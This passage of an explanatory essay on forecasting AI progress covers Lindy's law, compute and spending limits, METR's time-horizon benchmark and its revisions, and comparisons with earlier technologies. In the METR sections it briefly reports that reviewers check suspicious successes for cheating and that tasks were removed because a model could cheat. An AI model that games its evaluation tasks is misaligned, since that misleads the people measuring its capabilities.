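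The figure follows from a formula by the astrophysicist Gott (1993), which assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's whole life. The trend's future will be longer than its past only if the present falls in the first half of that life, which has a probability of one half. Its future will be more than twice as long as its past only if the present falls in the first third, which has a probability of one third. In general, the probability that a trend of age *a* lasts at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

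The median remaining life is seven years, but the 95% range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. The distribution also has no finite mean, as *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper on detecting alien technology, notes for this kind of distribution. The probability of very long lives falls too slowly for the average to settle. Counting possible futures up to 1,000 years ahead instead of 100 adds about 16 years to the average, counting up to 10,000 adds about 16 more, and each further tenfold extension adds about the same amount.

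"On average" can therefore only refer to the median here. For the mean remaining life to equal the trend's age, long lives must be rarer, as in the kind of distribution derived in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024). The chance of lasting two more years is then (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of the trend ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%. The median remaining life drops to 2.9 years. Both versions fit Lindy's law as stated in ordinary English.

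The result also depends on when the clock starts:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the deep-learning boom began | 14 years | 13% | 14 years |
| 2019, when large-scale language models took off | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| Late 2024, with the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and there is a case that this was late 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best models' scores on its index of capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. If the trend did change in late 2024, Alexander's rule gives about a 50% chance that it will change again within two years. But joelbkr doubts that a similar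 kink in METR's data is a real change of pace, because about 20 effective data points are too few to distinguish one from noise.

In either case, a trend can end by speeding up, as it did in late 2024, rather than by leveling off. If the rule gives the chance that the trend changes shape, the chance of a slowdown is that figure (22% or 50%) minus the chance of another acceleration.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that Gott's rule has "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power that Gott gave it. One weakness is that the rule assumes we observe a trend at a random moment, whereas people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become striking or has begun to worry them. Another is that the rule assumes near-total ignorance, and nobody is that ignorant about AI. Alexander accepts the second point. He recommends the rule for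 people who treat AI as a black box, and asks anyone who is sure that the trend will stop early to present a model of its causes. Anyone sure that it will last needs such a model too, because the rule gives the trend only a one-in-three chance of continuing for another 14 years.

### How successive S-curves make a steady trend

A trend can also outlast each method that produces it. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, then moved to a better one.

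A series of curves that each level off can add up to a nearly steady exponential trend. Suppose that researchers find a new method every three years, and that each method's contribution follows a logistic curve, which doubles every six months at first and then levels off at a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one. The total grows 2.0-fold in one year, 2.2-fold in the next and 2.3-fold in the third, and then the pattern repeats. A perfectly steady trend with the same long-run growth would grow 2.15-fold every year. With a little noise in the measurements, nobody could see the separate curves.

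AI since GPT-4 looks somewhat like this, with reinforcement learning taking over as the gains from bigger models shrank. On a longer scale, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted a separate logistic curve to each historical wave of AI development and found that the combination matched the record better than a single curve. The combination has many more adjustable numbers, which makes a better match nearly inevitable, so the result is weak evidence about the future.

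The next method may not arrive. If no method follows those with ceilings of 1, 10 and 100 in the calculation above, the total levels off at 111. A year before the final method reaches its inflection point, the total is only 13% below the old trend, so there is little warning. The airspeed record levelled off in this way at about 3,500 km/h. According to Alexander, governments and companies did not want a faster aircraft enough to pay for one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which multiplies the curves instead of adding them, also gets fast growth up to the last inflection point and a plateau after it.

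### Modelling the causes instead of extending the line

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can sometimes predict a bend before it appears in the data. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how many people are still susceptible to a disease can estimate the ceiling on cases without having to guess it from the first hundred. For AI, the known drivers are spending, chips, data and better algorithms.

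*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of this kind, in which the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need computing power. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under these assumptions their growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would therefore take twice as long to double.

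Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. In their model, AI completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than by 2029 as it would if the past trend continued. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

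As a check, they looked at two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose roughly as the model requires over a 10,000-fold range of computing power, with some levelling off at the top. They did not consider this result decisive.

The weakest assumption is that only computing power limits research. This rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research themselves, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. Some algorithmic improvements may also need few experiments, and so little computing power. joelbkr, who co-wrote the paper, has since come to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown in the growth of computing power matters. If so, the model could be right about the effect of a slowdown and still be of little use as a forecast.

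A fitted line generally reflects every cause of progress, including ones nobody has identified, but it can't be used to predict when a cause will run out. A model of the individual causes can be used to predict this, but it leaves out whatever its builders did not think of. For example, a model built in 2023 around bigger training runs would have missed reasoning. Nobody can yet say which approach works better for long-run AI forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has few forecasts whose dates have passed.

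### How long the inputs can keep growing

According to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the total growth rate. Most of the growth has therefore come from spending more money. If budgets stopped rising, better chips alone would increase computing power only about 1.5-fold a year.

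Epoch AI thinks these trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Its longer study, *AI in 2030*, reached the same view in 2025 after examining investment, chips, data and energy separately. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. A rough estimate is therefore that growth will stay near its current pace for about four more years, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

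**Spending** is the easiest limit to calculate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs each cost about $500 million in computing. If that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $75 billion after four years and more than $900 billion after six. Companies could reach $75 billion if revenue keeps rising quickly, since it is half of what OpenAI and Anthropic together may be earning a year by the end of 2026. But $900 billion would be close to 1% of world output, spent on a single model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this limit as running "out of GDP".

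**Chip supply** may limit growth sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the share of those chips they need doubles every year. As a made-up example, if the largest run used 3% of a year's new chips, the largest run about five years later would need all of that year's new chips.

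New capacity also takes longer to build as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a company can buy chips in about half a year, build a data centre in one to two years, and get a new chip factory in four to five. Investors usually wait to see the returns on one project before they pay for one ten times as large, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend implied.

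That slowdown has not clearly begun. The 2025 estimate started from growth of about 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's stock of computing power. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, expects the growth of computing power and the supply of natural text to slow after 2028, so the evidence so far doesn't count against it.

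Some early arguments that AI progress would reach a ceiling rested mainly on a shortage of data. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a computational neuroscientist, argued that AI would soon have read most of what people have written and would level off near the knowledge of a very intelligent human. A reader replied that people learn from far less text, so better algorithms must be possible. The author answered that evolution may have done much of the human brain's training in advance. Companies have since partly overcome the shortage by training models on problems with checkable answers, which they can produce in large numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes filtering pre-training text as probably a one-time gain, but suggests that companies could expand the supply of data for later training and partly automate its production.

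Algorithms are the hardest input to forecast. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the low estimate gives a 27-fold gain and the high one a 216,000-fold gain. Even with an exact count of the chips companies will buy by 2029, a forecast of what those chips could achieve would be uncertain by a factor of several thousand. The rate of improvement may also change. If algorithms improve mainly through large experiments, a shortage of chips would slow them too, and if AI takes over more of the research, they could improve faster than they ever have.

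## A test case: the length of task AI can complete

Most benchmarks are too short-lived to show a long trend, because the best models soon score near the maximum and researchers move on to a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by rating each task by how long a skilled human needs for it, so that a ten-second task and an eight-hour task are on the same scale. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the result the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin himself thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most office workers.

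### How METR measures a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA contains 66 small software tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning projects meant to take an expert about eight hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

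METR pays specialists with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no usable time, an expert estimates one. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks in the current set have estimated times.

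Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. For each model METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. This logistic curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, not progress over time.

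For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives a success rate of 91% on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. The success rate falls to 80% at about 70 minutes, so someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

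A model with a 50% success rate may succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

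### The doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the points on the chart. GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, o1 40 minutes, GPT-5 three hours and Opus 4.6 twelve hours.

In the original study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. An exponential curve matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

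That post warned that the faster pace might be an artefact of METR's tasks, which are mostly coding, the work AI companies concentrate on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this worry some support. It found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

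### The dispute over the curve's shape

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued growth. METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to time horizons put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and his co-authors fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

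They also proposed a model with two parts, on the theory that pre-training had stopped delivering and that reasoning had taken over:

time horizon = *γ*₁ × base ability × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning ability)

The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each ability follows its own curve over time. With logistic curves, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The researchers also tried exponential curves and splines, flexible curves made by joining short pieces.

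They compared the fits by averaging the squared differences between each model's measured and fitted time horizons. The last column below is the square root of that average, in minutes, the unit of METR's data.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
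| Two parts, both splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The comparison favours the single logistic curve because the researchers chose that curve to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises proportional errors. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares, whereas missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds about 29. The table therefore mostly shows how well each curve fits the last few models. The researchers also score all the curves on the same data they fitted them to, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. They acknowledge both problems and describe their goal as "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

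Later models went far above the single curve. o3 and Grok 4, released on either side of June 2025, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling, which is twice the level at the inflection point, was probably a little over three hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes, though its uncertainty range began at 110. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its range as 5.3 to 66 hours, all above the ceiling. METR had by then changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but even if the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by as much, it would have been nearly eight hours on the old tasks.

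The two-part model is harder to judge because the plateau it predicts comes after June 2026, and METR's original series had ended by then. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at a little over six hours. Both projections were already too low by February 2026.

METR rejects logistic fits because the data cannot determine a ceiling until growth slows, and the paper's fit shows this. It had the smallest error in the table, but it put the ceiling at roughly a quarter of the level METR measured within two weeks.

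### Revisions to the measure

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, a model could cheat or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made little difference.

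The models had not changed, but their time horizons did:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but METR had not retested any model from before 2023. A choice of tasks that METR considers a clear improvement therefore made the estimated doubling time for recent models about a fifth shorter than it had been the month before.

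In March METR removed a term from its curve fitting that had mistakenly penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so METR has few results on tasks longer than their 50% point to constrain the curve, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

METR's researchers then tried other reasonable choices to see how much they mattered for Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Most of these lowered its 12 hours:

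- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public gave about seven hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of RE-Bench projects on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success gave nine hours. The model's results had improved and its time horizon had fallen, because a curve that no longer has to explain failures on easy tasks can be steeper.
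- Allowing for errors in the human times lowered the figure by perhaps 25% to 40%. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates.

These adjustments mostly fall within METR's published ranges, which are about a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

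The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The January revision changed the slope because it moved the horizons of weak and strong models in opposite directions.

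This also limits the force of Witkin's objection that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If they are all faster than ordinary programmers, every horizon is too short but the trend still holds. The trend would be wrong if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

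### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure, and none of them took a person more than 30 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because the failures put an upper limit on the estimate. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

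In May METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the original series ended there.

Saturation can look exactly like a plateau. Suppose, as an illustration, that a benchmark consists entirely of one-hour tasks, that *β* is 1, and that AI's time horizon doubles every four months without ever slowing down. The score would go like this:

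| Months | Time horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 12 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 20 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 28 | 32 hours | 97% |

The gain per four months rises to 17 points and then shrinks to three. These scores lie exactly on a logistic curve with its inflection point at month eight, so someone who fitted one would correctly predict a ceiling of 100%. But that ceiling is a limit of the benchmark, and the AI in the example is improving as fast at month 28 as it was at the start.

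METR's chart had a similar problem by the spring of 2026, although the horizons did not flatten. If METR had kept testing new models on the same tasks, it could only have reported "at least 16 hours" for each, and the line would have gone flat. Other evidence from those months suggested that AI capabilities had not levelled off. In April METR published early results from MirrorCode, a separate benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding jobs that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines.

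Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's test had reached its limit only for people content with 50% success. He says its tasks could still measure plenty of improvement at 80% or 95%, and he is right, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. But the 80% figures are at least as sensitive to the method as the 50% ones, and fitting other reasonable curves would double them for some recent models. Measuring at 99% would require many more very short tasks, and METR says a few faulty ones could then distort the result.

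### Equal steps on the chart

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, and this matters a great deal for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and admissions tests, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. They let difficulty depend on the time humans need in any way that fit the data, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average.

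Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. An AI that could do three-minute tasks half the time was therefore already close to managing 30-minute ones. Going from three to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The reanalysis is arguably better than the original. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on some families of tasks and tested them on the others. Their estimates did better than a strong version of METR's method on all 12 scores they used. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The improvement for any single model was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

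They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the points nearly coincided with METR's. METR's line seems to be a good record of growing ability on software tasks, but its conversion of that ability to human time is doubtful. Compared with later progress, the progress from four minutes to 40, roughly in 2023 and 2024, was probably smaller than those times suggest.

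Nobody knows where the next flat or steep stretch will be. If one-week tasks are only slightly harder for AI than one-day tasks, a modest improvement would take the time horizon from a day to a week, and the chart would show a sudden acceleration. If they are much harder, AI could improve steadily for a year while the chart showed a plateau. Extending METR's line past 30 hours assumes neither will happen, and a conventional fit to the existing tasks cannot test that assumption.

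### Why a time horizon is not a measure of jobs

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that many early readers took METR's study as proof that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of anyone's job. Its human testers are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would need less time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result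 instead of running a test on it.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't measure the volume of work, so an AI that solves a thousand one-hour problems has only shown that it can do one-hour tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough comparison with real work. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone an estimated 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figures were 13% and 35%. If the tasks in each group took three and six hours, METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of about 54 minutes in March and two hours 20 minutes in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range of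 METR's estimates. But the October time horizon is at most a seventh of what METR measured for Mythos Preview five months earlier.

The same calculation gives an 80% time horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, which is hardly any growth. Naam similarly concludes from OpenAI's data that at 80% success the company's real horizon has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both calculations are crude because they use only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. People may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, the success rate on several-hour tasks doubled while reliability on short ones may have barely moved, so a forecaster could find rapid progress or very little, depending on whether they use the 50% or the 80% threshold.

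### The Epoch index and METR's newer measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does not depend on a single set of tasks. A benchmark can compare models only while their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links many benchmarks statistically. Its method, like Nguyen and Fithian's, comes from item-response theory.

Suppose, as an invented example of the linking, that model A gets 60% on an easy test and model B gets 90%. On a hard test, B gets 10% and model C gets 50%. In the simplest version of the theory, the gap between two models is the difference in the natural logarithms of their odds of success. B's odds on the easy test are 9 to 1 and A's are 1.5 to 1, a gap of 1.8. C's odds on the hard test are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, a gap of 2.2. C is therefore 4.0 above A, although the two never took the same test. Linking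 scores this way lets a harder benchmark replace a saturated one without breaking the trend.

However, the index has no natural unit. Someone who has never seen a benchmark can understand seven hours of human work but not seven index points. Comparing speeds on the index also assumes that each point represents the same amount of progress, which nobody can check directly.

The index and the time horizon can give different impressions of the same model. Mythos Preview caused alarm by going off the end of METR's chart, but Marcus points to a graph of Naam's on which it was not far above its trend on the Epoch index. Later evidence, however, does show faster progress on a similar index. METR studied Anthropic's models using the company's own version, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times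 as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions.

METR has also tried measuring AI ability in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The measure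 counts partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail score, but it covers only one contest, which people had already worked on for two years.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a successor to the original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence from tests of public models on skills needed for AI research, and describes those skills as increasingly hard to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

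The results were much weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and by the same account its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly judge whether a model did well. Choosing research questions also takes judgement, so extending the coding trend to predict fully automated AI research assumes that models' judgement will improve at a similar pace.

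## Comparing AI with earlier technologies

METR's tasks can't show whether AI's judgement will catch up with its coding, or how well AI will do jobs that take people months. To fill such gaps, forecasters often compare AI with older technologies whose histories are known. Some argue that AI may be slow to change the economy because factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Others argue that AI may keep improving because solar power kept growing long after experts expected it to slow down. Both conclusions depend almost entirely on which older cases the forecaster picks.

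### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of predicting how a project will turn out. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* studies the project itself, including the plan, the people and the obstacles they can foresee. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* looks mainly at how similar projects went. Kahneman learned the difference while working on a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked its most experienced member how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years. The expert had known those figures but had still given an optimistic estimate, like everyone else, and the book took eight years.

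Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind (the *reference class*), records how far each went over budget, and uses those overruns to correct the new estimate, without having to predict what will go wrong. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost $500 million, and that among 50 finished rail projects, half overran by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 60%. The city should budget $700 million if it accepts an even chance of overspending, or $800 million if it wants an 80% chance of staying within budget.

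Forecasting from past cases suits tram lines because cities have built many of them, the records include the failures, and engineers will build the next one much as they built the last. AI forecasters have only a handful of very different technologies to compare AI with, and they mostly remember the famous ones.

### The reference-class problem

A case belongs to many classes, and the probability estimated for it may depend on which class is used. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The figure might be 8% for men of his age, 20% for smokers of his age and 3% for marathon runners. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as frequency within a class, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rule doesn't help much here, because smokers and runners overlap without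 either group containing the other, and there may be too few marathon runners who smoke for reliable statistics.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects not only Reichenbach's theory but also theories that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, unless they say so little that they give no guidance. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. The man has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and there may be no single chance behind them. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but the insurer still has to decide which one to use when setting a premium.

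The same problem is larger for AI, which fits into several classes with different histories. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning one that nearly every industry can use. It is also an expensive engineering race, the latest of several attempts to build a thinking machine, and a set of apps that people talk to for hours.

### AI as a normal technology

Sceptics about rapid change usually start by comparing AI with electricity, computers and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI belongs with these technologies. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control of it.

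Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often run together. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals and firms decide to use them, and society slowly reorganises around them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. The full benefits of electricity, computers and the internet took several decades of building, use and improvement to arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for AI to skip this process.

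AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved by practising and learning from the results, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can cause crashes, whereas losing a chess game does no harm. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how far this limit applies to other uses of AI. Cotra says progress can be delayed because developers have to wait for real-world data and because people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs. Both delays are much smaller for software that developers can test in simulation.

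Whether AI has spread faster than personal computers depends on the measure of adoption. Within two years of the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of American adults had used the technology, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots can be free, and that most of the 40% used AI infrequently. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than computers did.

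They raised similar objections in September 2025 to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than other famous apps. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that the other apps in the chart had faced obstacles to growth that ChatGPT hadn't. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. Other apps had grown as fast as ChatGPT or faster, including Threads, which they call "something of a dud".

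The September article also corrected a common misreading. Interest in the essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, which the two found strange. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence of whether they were right. They argued that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and denied sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They conceded that they would probably be wrong altogether if AI began to improve itself.

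In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the claim further in *AI as Normal Technology*, explaining that their argument about the slow spread of technology through firms applies to jobs and growth. A criminal who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. The history of electric motors is therefore little guide to how soon AI will cause serious hacking, and their argument on that risk depends on whether defenders can prepare quickly enough. They also reject nuclear weapons as a model for controlling AI, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known.

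Critics of Kapoor and Narayanan often accept their forecast but reject their description of AI as a normal technology. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal. By their account, he agrees with them about the labour market, since economic growth in the United States has been average and unemployment is below 5%. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities emerge that its developers didn't foresee. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She asks whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Past productivity figures can't show whether it will, so she can agree with nearly all of their essay's economics and still reject its claim that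 AI is a normal technology.

### Progress that stopped

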